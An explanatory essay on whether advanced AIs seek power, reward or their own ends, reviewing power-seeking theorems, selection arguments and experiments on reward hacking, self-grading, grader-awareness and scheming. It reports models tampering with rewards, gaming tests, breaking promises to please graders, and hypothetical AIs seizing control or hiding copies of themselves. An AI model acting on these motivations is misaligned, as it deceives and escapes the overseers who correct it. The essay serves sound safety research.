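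Real choices seldom have this structure, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. It may predict little about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive options such as a quiet life.

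The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In Tarsney's summary, he argues that the power-seeking theorems do not show what they are meant to, and in particular do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. The fork example shows that many goals favour staying out of the scrapyard, but not that a machine would try to lock up its owner, succeed, or then take over the street. Tarsney agrees that the theorems depend on specific assumptions about goals and environments. His own more general results do not establish those further steps either, and he does not claim that real AIs' goals are anything like random.

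### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, questions whether an advanced AI must have a goal of the relevant kind. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he writes that programmers could build an intelligent system that picks actions without rating their consequences. Arguments that irrational agents can be exploited apply only to agents that already have preferences.

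Saying that the system acts *as if* it maximised utility doesn't distinguish it from other agents, since by Dewey's argument they all do. A reader of Shah's essay adds that even a rock perfectly maximises the utility of behaving like a rock, an argument Shah says he had made two posts earlier.

This freedom to define utility over anything also affects how many random goals favour power. Suppose the household machine makes ten movements of its gripper, each to the left or the right, and someone gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences its own random utility. Half the sequences begin with a movement to the left, so the sequence with the highest utility is equally likely to begin either way. This is true even if moving right first would switch on a generator, because a generator is useful for changing the world and these goals concern only the movements. The pull towards power therefore appears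 when goals are about outcomes that power can affect, and choosing goals at random does not guarantee that they are.

Shah still thinks it quite likely that superintelligent systems would pursue goals by default, because systems that do so are economically efficient. But he thinks this depends on what people choose to build. They might instead build systems that follow instructions with common sense, or collections of services that each work on short tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that humans have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind where their values are stored. This is a fair objection to assuming that an AI has one overriding goal, but a weaker objection to the claim that it would seek resources, since an agent with twenty goals may need electricity for most of them.

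### "Random" needs a measure

The three-in-four result depends on treating the kitchen, the cellar and the garden as separate end states with independent utilities. If the machine cares only about whether it is switched on, those three have the same utility, and the chance falls to one in two. Dividing the garden into 98 spots with independent utilities gives 101 end states and raises the chance to 100 in 101. The house is the same in each case, so a claim about what "most goals" favour requires a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of goals.

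Turner and colleagues count every arrangement equally, but they acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Tarsney shows that even a careful definition of randomness can leave the answer open. He requires only that the probability measure over utility functions treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each.

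| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, and the other wants the power to bring about its one good outcome. A measure can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions and still make almost all agents the same type. He proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose under every such measure.

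Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against counting arguments more generally. There are vastly more ways for a neural network to label its training photographs correctly and new ones incorrectly than to label both correctly. Going by that count alone, we would expect networks to fail on new photographs, but they often do well because training does not select evenly from all the networks that fit the data. By the same reasoning, a large number of possible bad goals is weak evidence about how often training produces one.

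This objection defeats any argument that counts goals and treats the result as a probability. But it does not show that bad goals are unlikely, and a defender can reply by arguing for a better measure, though the main candidates give quite different results.

One way to choose a goal at random is to give every complete state of the world its own independent random utility. The AI's preferred state is then equally likely to be any state, and nearly all states look like noise. Similarly, fewer than one in a thousand of all 1,000-bit strings has a description shorter than 990 bits. A powerful agent with such a goal would need enormous control to put every particle in the right place, and a person looking at the result would see only noise. This way of choosing goals supports both halves of the random-goal claim, but hardly anybody expects an AI to have a goal whose description is as long as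 a complete description of the universe.

Another way to choose goals at random is to weight them by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit of description, as AIXI does for programs. This makes goals that call for repeated patterns, such as "as many paperclips as possible", much more likely than goals that call for noise. Maximizing the sum of a register is also a simple goal. Suppose that in the machine's own programming language the register goal takes 20 bits and the sand-counting goal takes 60. The register goal is then 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. In a language built to describe beaches, the lengths might be reversed. If description length is measured in the machine's own language, a typical random goal is about the machine's inputs, so the random-goal claim and the specification claim are nearly the same.

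Predicting what an AI will pursue requires weighting goals by how often training produces them in the systems people actually build, and symmetry arguments cannot provide those weights.

### Would most goals lead to worthless futures?

Yudkowsky claims that most random utility functions would result in sterile, boring futures, because the agents would not value things like novelty and diversity as people do. This is plausible for goals that have nothing to do with people. A galaxy of paperclips would contain no friendship or music, though some of the machinery that makes the paperclips might have experiences worth having.

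He also makes a stronger claim, that value is fragile. Losing even one part of human values could leave the future with almost nothing of worth. One of his examples is an agent that has every human value except boredom, and so replays the best possible experience forever. This claim is about goals that are nearly right, so a person could reject it and still accept the claim about random goals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the stronger claim in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen for it is "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two measures can agree over an ordinary range and diverge at the extremes. Suppose the household machine values a warm kitchen, and its owner likes the kitchen at 21°C. Between 10°C and 21°C, a warmer kitchen is better by both standards. If the machine finds a way to heat the kitchen to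 500°C, their agreement over the lower range doesn't protect the owner.

Carlsmith does not think this proves that a goal must be exactly right, because somebody would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The researcher Katja Grace has also pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are somewhat unusual, because each removes a whole component of what people value. A machine that aimed for a temperature of 21.5°C would also have a slightly wrong goal, but its owner would hardly notice.

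The argument also seems to prove too much, because it has no threshold for how different two sets of values must be before it applies. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a convincing simulation. Their ideals would destroy nearly all value by Yudkowsky's standard. Two people with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might then each regard the other as little better than a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, either small differences matter less than the argument implies, or something such as agreement after reflection keeps people's values close enough together. The second possibility would need evidence and might not extend to AIs.

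The register machine is a poor example of fragile value, because its makers could have built it without making even a small mistake about what the owner likes. They could fix a slightly wrong goal about the world by making it more accurate, but to fix the register machine they would have to give it a goal about something else.

### What each goal does with the surplus

A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible can make as many from its millionth tonne of steel as from its first. A machine whose goal concerns the reading in its own register can use the extra steel only to make an already safe reading slightly safer. In the simplest comparison, then, the first machine would fill space with paperclips, while the second would build protection around the small core that holds its register.

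But the contrast depends on the details of each goal as well as on whether it is about inputs.

| Goal | What another tonne of matter becomes |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, anywhere | More paperclips |
| One exact arrangement of all matter | Part of that arrangement |
| An accurate count of the sand on Boracay | Checks on the count, and defences for the island |
| A reading that cannot go above 10 | Guards, spare parts and energy reserves around the register |
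| The largest number a register can hold | More memory |

The sand-counter behaves much like the guardian of a register, even though its goal is about the world. The machine with an unlimited register has a goal about its inputs, yet it fills space with memory chips. The random-goal claim implies tiling only if, under typical goals, value adds up across places without limit.

Carlsmith notes that people discussing misaligned AI tend to imagine something like a utilitarian that wants one ideal pattern everywhere. A goal such as curing cancer, or the jumble of aims that training might produce, need not have that form.

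Whether a goal is spread out or local would also affect which way resources travel. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* suggests that an agent with a goal it can achieve anywhere would send probes to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. An agent with a local goal would bring matter and energy home. An observer near the Earth might see both agents launch the same probes and learn their purpose only from whether the probes brought resources back.

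### Does competition favour goals that help their holder survive?

A machine that makes paperclips uses steel and energy that a rival could use for growth. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that didn't divert resources this way would eventually displace those that did. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops the idea. It accepts the plain orthogonality thesis, agreeing that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not make an agent kind, but it argues against expecting such agents to last. To keep its goal, a paperclip maximiser must keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that value capability for its own sake. The essay predicts that the winners will be agents whose final goal is more intelligence.

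Selection against a small waste can be severe if it lasts long enough. Suppose two populations of machines start at the same size and could each grow by 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its resources on paperclips every year and reinvests the rest. After 500 years, the second population is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ times the size of the first, or less than 1% of its size.

A patient paperclip maximiser would avoid the waste by reinvesting everything now and making its paperclips after it had won. It would grow as fast as its rival, so selection could act only on the resources it used to remember its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximiser can behave this way, but doubts that its goal would survive centuries of reflection and self-modification. Whether the goal would survive depends partly on how strongly an agent guards its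 goals. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Competition need not favour intelligence either. A reader of the essay points out that ants thrive because they suit their surroundings, and suggests that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

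Agents with goals about their inputs would face the same pressure. An agent that uses a delusion box and can no longer observe its surroundings would probably lose to one that can. An agent that tampers only with its reward and keeps gathering energy to protect it could compete quite well, because almost everything it does also helps it survive. Competition might therefore eliminate the first kind of agent and leave the second.

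The argument is weakest when an agent has the most surplus. An agent with close rivals has little to spare, but once it has defeated them all, selection between agents stops and it can start making the paperclips it had postponed. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this kind of lock-in as the strongest objection to its case. The paper argues that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. Those tasks require intelligence, but a ruler that does them well could still spend everything left over on paperclips.

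## Does training produce AIs that want reward?

The makers of today's language models rely on training, including reinforcement learning, rather than writing in a goal as the register machine's makers did. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs tests on code.

Suppose the makers have trained the household machine this way for a year, with each evening's dial reading as the score, and it now cooks excellent dinners. It might cook out of habit, or because it wants the owner to be satisfied. It might also be a reward-seeker, a trained AI that chooses actions because it expects reward for them. As long as good dinners and high scores go together, nobody can tell from the dinners which of these motives the machine has.

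### Turner and Cotra on what reward does

Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking appear in the previous section, argued in 2022 that trained systems usually won't come to want reward. His argument concerns algorithms that adjust a network directly after each attempt. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the network is representing rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens the connections between those representations. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, no update has strengthened a plan to press it. Pressing it would also turn the robot into one that no longer collects rubbish, so a robot that wants to collect rubbish has a reason not to press it.

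Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanies reward as strongly as for reward itself, so the fact that it selects for high reward doesn't show that it will produce systems that pursue high reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

In the same year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* that a capable system would learn to pursue reward. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a very wide range of difficult tasks, with scores from human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex becomes a good planner and comes to understand that it is a model in training, how the training works, and how the people who score it think. Those people make systematic mistakes, so on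 some tasks a deceitful answer scores higher than an honest one, and training pushes Alex to use what it knows about its graders.

Both arguments concern that step. Turner's robot never has to choose between rubbish and reward during training, whereas Alex often has to choose between honesty and reward. In an example with invented numbers, the graders judge 950 of 1,000 tasks correctly and prefer a deceitful answer on the other 50. A model that always answers honestly gets full marks on 950 tasks, while one that gives the graders what they like gets full marks on all 1,000, so each of the graders' 50 mistakes pushes the model away from honesty.

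But the graders' mistakes don't determine what replaces honesty. A habit of sounding confident might earn most of the extra marks without any thought of graders. Cotra's argument therefore shows more convincingly that training disfavors straightforward honesty than that it favors a desire for reward. Her conclusion about danger depends less on Alex wanting reward than one might expect, because she thinks that once people lose control of its surroundings, Alex will have reason to seize power whether it wants reward or something else. If Magma catches and punishes a failed attempt, Alex may become more patient. She assumes throughout that companies race ahead, that this kind of training scales up to very powerful models, and that developers take only basic precautions.

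Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. His robot learned about reward late, after other habits had formed. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that primarily wants the reward signal. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to tamper with the signal itself, and do all this without training designed to make it do so.

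### Motivations that score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to organise the possibilities in December 2025. They call it the behavioral selection model. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's follow-up of January 2026, explains, it rests on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In simplified form the graph is:

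action → result of the task → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → later consequences

Training strengthens some patterns of thought inside the network and weakens others. A pattern has influence in deployment if it still shapes the AI's choices once people put the AI to work. Mallen and Shlegeris call a motivation "fit" if acting on it leads to a lot of this influence. They find three main families of motivations that would be as fit as possible, which differ in which step of the chain they aim for.

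| Motivation | What it aims at | Why the household machine cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or something just before it, such as reward | A good dinner earns a high score |
| Schemer | Something that influence would later bring about | The makers would retrain a bad cook before it could carry out its plans |
| Mixture of narrower drives | Things well before reward | Separate urges to chop, season and serve happen to earn high scores |

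All three machines cook equally well and so score the same, which means that the one the makers get depends on how easily training produces each. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have one goal that applies everywhere, and training may favour a pattern it can strengthen on every task. The schemer also has to reason, roughly, "get a good score now, because it serves my long-term plan, and stop when it doesn't". Training never uses the second half of that thought, so it may weaken and leave a fitness-seeker. The mixture doesn't need this reasoning, but it needs many drives that together cover every task.

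These considerations are suggestive at best, and Mallen says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. Motivations the makers would welcome can also be close to maximally fit if the makers reward only what they intend. The model is most useful as a warning that a good record in training supports all of these explanations equally.

### What different fitness-seekers want

Mallen argues that researchers have focused too much on reward, because an AI could aim at several neighbouring points in the chain for the same reasons it might aim at reward. Which one it aims at affects how much of its own behaviour it cares about at any moment and how far ahead it looks.

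The classic reward-seeker wants a high score for the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so it need not match one conversation or one evening. If the makers ask the household machine after dinner to report any cheating, and reward it separately for honest reports, the report belongs to a new episode. So a machine that taped the dial earlier that evening might truthfully confess to it.

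A narrower fitness-seeker cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its present action. In basic reinforcement learning, that depends on the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is the discount factor. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, which developers apply to every action in it. An AI that wants a high return on each action then behaves the same as one that wants a high reward on the episode. The two can behave differently if developers also score each action individually. Suppose a shortcut raises the current action's score by one point but lowers the next action's score by three. An AI that wants a high total for the episode would not take the shortcut, whereas one that cares only about the current action would. Mallen thinks the second AI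 may be safer because taking over the world requires more than one action, but he puts little weight on this because the AI might cooperate with itself across actions.

An influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward to get there. Developers can notice an ordinary reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the AI full control of its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training process inside an isolated computer, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is close to a laboratory version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An influence-seeker would turn the offer down, because developers don't deploy systems that accept.

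| What it wants | How far ahead it looks | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the episode | To the end of what it takes to be the episode | Accepts, if it believes the offer |
| High return on the present action | As far as later rewards count towards that action | Probably accepts, if it believes the offer |
| Influence in deployment | Through the deployment | Refuses |
| A schemer's long-term goal | Decades or more | Refuses |

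A short episode limits how far ahead a reward-seeker has reason to plan, as with the machine that guarded its tape only until midnight. But if the household machine treats its whole working life as one episode, it could score well by seizing permanent control of the dial.

The honest test has two weaknesses. The first is that an AI may suspect that its developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does, and it will be right if they have done so before. The second is that developers who find a reward-seeker will probably keep training until the sign disappears, which may produce a system that wants what they want but may also produce an influence-seeker that knows how to pass the test. Mallen considers this a more realistic path to trouble than misalignment nobody ever saw. On this path, developers notice several warning signs, remove the signs, and deploy the resulting system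 under pressure from competitors.

### When would training favour thinking about reward?

*Physics of RL*, a post with a toy mathematical model, takes up the question that the causal graph leaves open. It sorts every attempt at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If *p* is the share that involve such reasoning, the expected reward is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

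where *S* is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and *L* is the average when it relies on skills local to the task. Training can raise this total by improving either skill or by changing *p*.

An example with invented numbers shows why the outcome isn't obvious. Suppose *p* is 0.01, *S* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.5, so reasoning about reward helps but is rare. Training pushes *p* up in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*), or about 0.001, and pushes the local skill up in proportion to (1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *L*), or about 0.25. The local skill improves about 250 times as fast, so it overtakes reasoning about reward before that habit can spread.

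Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and reasoning about reward carries over fully between them while local skills don't carry over at all. The pushes on *p* add up to about 1, four times the push on any one local skill, and practice at reasoning about reward also accumulates across tasks. Reward-seeking can then win from the same rare start. The post's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs, and the graph of one against the other is a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. If starting ten times rarer required five times as many kinds of task, starting a hundred times rarer would require about twenty-five times as many.

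The model assumes most of the conditions that produce this result, including an advantage for reasoning about reward and effects that simply add up across tasks. It also ignores any penalty for long reasoning. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real training run. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents a second toy model, which focuses on the starting point. It finds that what a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to try first, because strategies that succeed early get more practice. This fits well with Turner's second thoughts about language models. If a model has read a great deal about AIs that chase reward, its *p* may not start near zero.

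### Models that mark their own work

The experiment closest to direct tampering with a reward signal is the 2025 study by Africa and Ting, which let language models grade themselves. Their formal argument assumes that reward lies between 0 and 1, that an honest step earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1, and that an agent can always get exactly 1 by tampering. With a discount factor of γ, tampering forever yields a total reward of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by tampering forever yields at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so tampering earns more however little the agent cares about the future. The proof also assumes that tampering always works and that nobody ever punishes it or removes the option.

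They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds. In the first condition, the reward was the model's true performance. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from tying the reward to the grade.

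When the Llama model's marks for its own summaries set its reward, it soon earned about 0.95 per round while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward depended on true performance, accuracy was about 0.20. The average mark exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when marks were the reward and by about 0.55 when they weren't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive accounts for roughly the other 0.37. On film reviews, where a right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 even when marks were the reward. Mistral inflated its marks at arithmetic too but got about three-quarters of the sums right, so a model can inflate its marks and still do the task well.

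The outcome is wireheading, but it isn't good evidence that either model wanted reward, because Turner's account predicts the same result. A model that happens to write a high mark gets a high reward, the algorithm makes high marks more likely, and after a few hundred rounds the model writes them out of habit. Africa and Ting could have distinguished between the two explanations by telling the trained models that low marks would now earn reward. A model acting purely out of habit would keep writing high marks, while one that sought reward and believed them would switch to low marks.

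### Cheating on tests, and what it leads to

Most evidence from larger models concerns reward hacking, where the model still produces something for the grader to score. For example, a coding model might write out the answers a test expects instead of a program that calculates them. Tampering with the reward itself has been much rarer. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with easy cases such as telling users what they want to hear and progressing to more sophisticated ones. They then gave it a chance to edit its own reward code, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

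Reward hacking becomes more common with reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found some cheating in every model it tested, and, averaged across models, reinforcement learning raised the rate on all but one of the evaluations. The models had trained largely on mathematics and programming, so they may have learned particular tricks there and carried them over. Their written reasoning doesn't settle whether they want reward, because training may have changed what they think or only what they put into words.

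Anthropic's November 2025 study examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat in the company's own production training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the study showed that rewarding behaviour the developers did not intend can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour in situations unrelated to the cheating. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly.

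A later experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same pattern but makes that explanation look incomplete. Misalignment rose clearly around the time a model started to hack, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. The experiment also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present hacking as acceptable. Models trained that way scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to hack. Hacking earned reward with or without the instruction, so reward alone can't explain the difference. How the model interpreted its own cheating seems to matter too. A person who breaks rules at work may start to think of themselves as dishonest, but someone whose job is to find security holes usually doesn't.

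### Reasoning about the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it concerns how they will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes outside the story of the task. They found that it increased during a stage of training aimed at capability, both in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and in newer models. The increase appeared in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment.

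A critical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes how the researchers read the transcripts. It also quotes their report that successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same stretch of training in which talk about grading increased. Similarly, a student who asks what the examiner is looking for may be planning to cheat, but is more often trying to understand the question.

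Evidence from inside the network avoids some of this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of a sample of training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which means it had been using that representation to score well.

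An incident outside training also fits the pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in July's attack on Hugging Face seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might want to understand the scorer because it values a high score, or because it has learned that understanding it helps with almost any task.

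### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A reward-seeker acts on what it believes the grader likes. Changing that belief should therefore change its behaviour, but not the behaviour of a model that follows its users' wishes or a fixed habit.

Telling a model in its instructions what the grader prefers works badly because capable models recognise the set-up as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which is how a reward-seeker that looks loyal would behave. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents describe the grader's preferences but never show an AI acting on them,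 so the model has no example to copy.

They also had to deal with what they call belief transfer. If the household machine learns that the grader likes basil, it may add basil because it infers that the owner likes basil too. Their solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite stories. One copy learns that the grader wants basil and the owner doesn't, and the other learns the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses basil, the measure is

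Δ = logit *R*(grader for, owner against) − logit *R*(grader against, owner for)

where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). This scale stops the measure from shrinking just because a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

They replaced basil with features of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. They first checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it had trouble with the model trained to please users, which sometimes leaned slightly towards the grader.

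They then applied it to four snapshots from o3's capability training, making 36 retrained copies of each. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to favor the grader over each alternative grew from the early snapshot to the late one. Preferences among users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later model had merely become more obedient to authorities in general.

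The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its programming task only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ, calculated from the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
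| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. So the late snapshot usually followed the grader's preference over that of the company that built it, whether that meant breaking the promise or keeping it. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave similar results, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

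Learning to cheat had a comparable effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

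The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The retraining may have changed more than the intended beliefs, although a side effect could explain the results only if it favoured the grader, and did so more in later snapshots. *Shallow Beliefs* used similar documents to teach models to say that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The models kept saying so in debate and under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent misalignment when they learned to hack. A belief that a model can defend may therefore still have little effect on how it develops, which is a reason for caution about the method. This is mainly a problem for negative results, because when two copies break a promise 87% and 9% of the time, the documents have plainly affected what they do.

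The o3 snapshots also came from a stage without safety training, and the public never used them. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than two of the training snapshots. Readers who discussed the result thought safety training probably explained the drop. It is harder to tell whether that training removed the tendency or only hid it, because a reward-seeker that learns graders dislike talk of reward has a good reason to stop talking about it.

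### Approval, reward and the number itself

Højmark and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far against the view that trained models have only fixed habits. A fixed habit of using double quotation marks would not reverse when the model learns that the grader prefers single ones. If the model instead has a very general habit of doing whatever it believes graders like, and this habit follows its beliefs about reward across different tasks, then it shows the pattern of choice that "wanting reward" describes.

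The experiment does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake. An AI that hoped to avoid retraining so that it could pursue some other goal later would also follow the grader's preferences. Researchers could distinguish these motives by changing what the model believes about the grader's power while keeping the grader's preferences the same. A model that wants approval only as protection should lose interest once it believes the grader can no longer affect its future.

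That possibility deserves testing, because reinforcement learning can strengthen strategic behaviour that it doesn't directly reward. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) started with a model built to behave differently when it believed nobody was watching. Further training on a reward that did not favour scheming made the difference larger. The experiment shows that training can amplify an existing tendency, but it provides little evidence of how often the tendency arises by itself.

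Wanting a grader's approval also differs from wanting a number. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise to finish its programming task, and in the tests of style it could write working code whichever quotation marks it used, so it never had to choose between reward and doing the work. The equivalent finding for the household machine would be that it still makes dinner but cooks whatever it thinks the judge likes, even when the owner would prefer something else. Africa and Ting's models did give up accuracy for a higher number, though a simple habit would explain that. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary training produces a system that meets Turner's standard, or one that accepts an honest offer of maximum reward and abandons its task.

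## What else might an AI do for its own sake, and what do present systems do without a task?

Reward is only one of the things an AI might want for itself. Suppose the household machine has no interest in the dial. It finishes the housework and uses its leftover energy to run a second rack of processors. Omohundro's account of AI drives predicts this choice for almost any goal. The machine may want the processors so that it can plan better dinners, but it may also value thinking for its own sake.

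### Means and ends

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list much the same means as Omohundro and suggest that a superintelligence might hide copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. An AI could improve and copy itself in these ways without valuing thinking or being numerous as ends in themselves.

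One way to tell whether a machine wants something as a means or an end is to see whether it still wants it when it is no longer useful. If the owner could guarantee that more planning would not improve dinner, a machine that wanted processors for planning would stop buying them, while one that valued thinking itself would keep buying them. A large surplus has a similar effect, because once planning has improved dinner as much as it can, more processors are worth having only for protection or for their own sake.

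*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies this distinction to exploration. People often explore because they enjoy it, but an agent can also explore because it has estimated the value of information, which is how much better its choices could be once it has found something out. Cohen's agent had this kind of reason to hold a card in front of its camera, and it did not need to be curious in the ordinary sense.

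The essay then imagines an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind. Once it expects almost no improvement from new kinds, it switches to the best one and eats that until the end of time. Exploration that serves another goal therefore uses a small part of a large surplus and then stops, while an AI that valued novelty for its own sake could spend the whole surplus on new cheesecakes.

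One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they don't foresee, such as treasure under an odd patch of earth. The essay answers that an AI could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, and set aside time for them. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* likewise argues that an AI has to do what curiosity makes people do, but need not value curiosity for its own sake.

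This argument is convincing that intelligence does not require a love of exploring, but weaker as a prediction that AIs will lack one. The essay suggests that an AI that began with a drive to explore might replace it with the calculation. But an AI that valued exploring for its own sake would have the same reason to refuse that change as Omohundro's chess robot has to refuse a switch to checkers, and the essay uses the same reasoning about other goals. It also grants that language models may end up with useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as people did.

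### Preferences about the AI's own activity

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in passing that an AI resembling a language model would plausibly have "many internally-directed preferences", and that maximising them would require bigger computers. These preferences concern the AI's own states or activity, such as its thoughts, the text it writes or how its code runs. The curiosity essay describes a hypothetical AI that likes code to use memory elegantly. Training strengthened this preference because elegance helped the AI with some other goal, and the preference remained after the AI had outgrown that goal.

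They offer no experiment to support the suggestion. Still, language models seem reasonable candidates, because nearly everything they do during training is read and write text. Any preferences they acquire in training may well be for text and reasoning rather than, say, steel.

Whether an AI with a liking of this kind needs a bigger computer depends on how it measures what it likes. Suppose the household machine likes bringing an argument to a neat close. If it wants one neat conclusion an evening, the computer in the kitchen is enough. If it wants as many as possible, every extra processor and every copy of itself directly adds to what it values. If it wants the longest argument that still closes neatly, it needs one ever-larger memory and has less use for copies.

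The suggestion therefore assumes that at least some of the preferences have no natural limit. This is more plausible than it sounds, because if a superintelligence cares about a hundred, ten thousand or ten million strange things, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a single preference without a limit would be enough to use up whatever resources the others left.

Unlike the register machine, a machine with an unlimited preference for its own thoughts could use every extra joule to produce more of them, so it would behave more like a paperclip maximiser.

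### Curiosity as a goal about inputs

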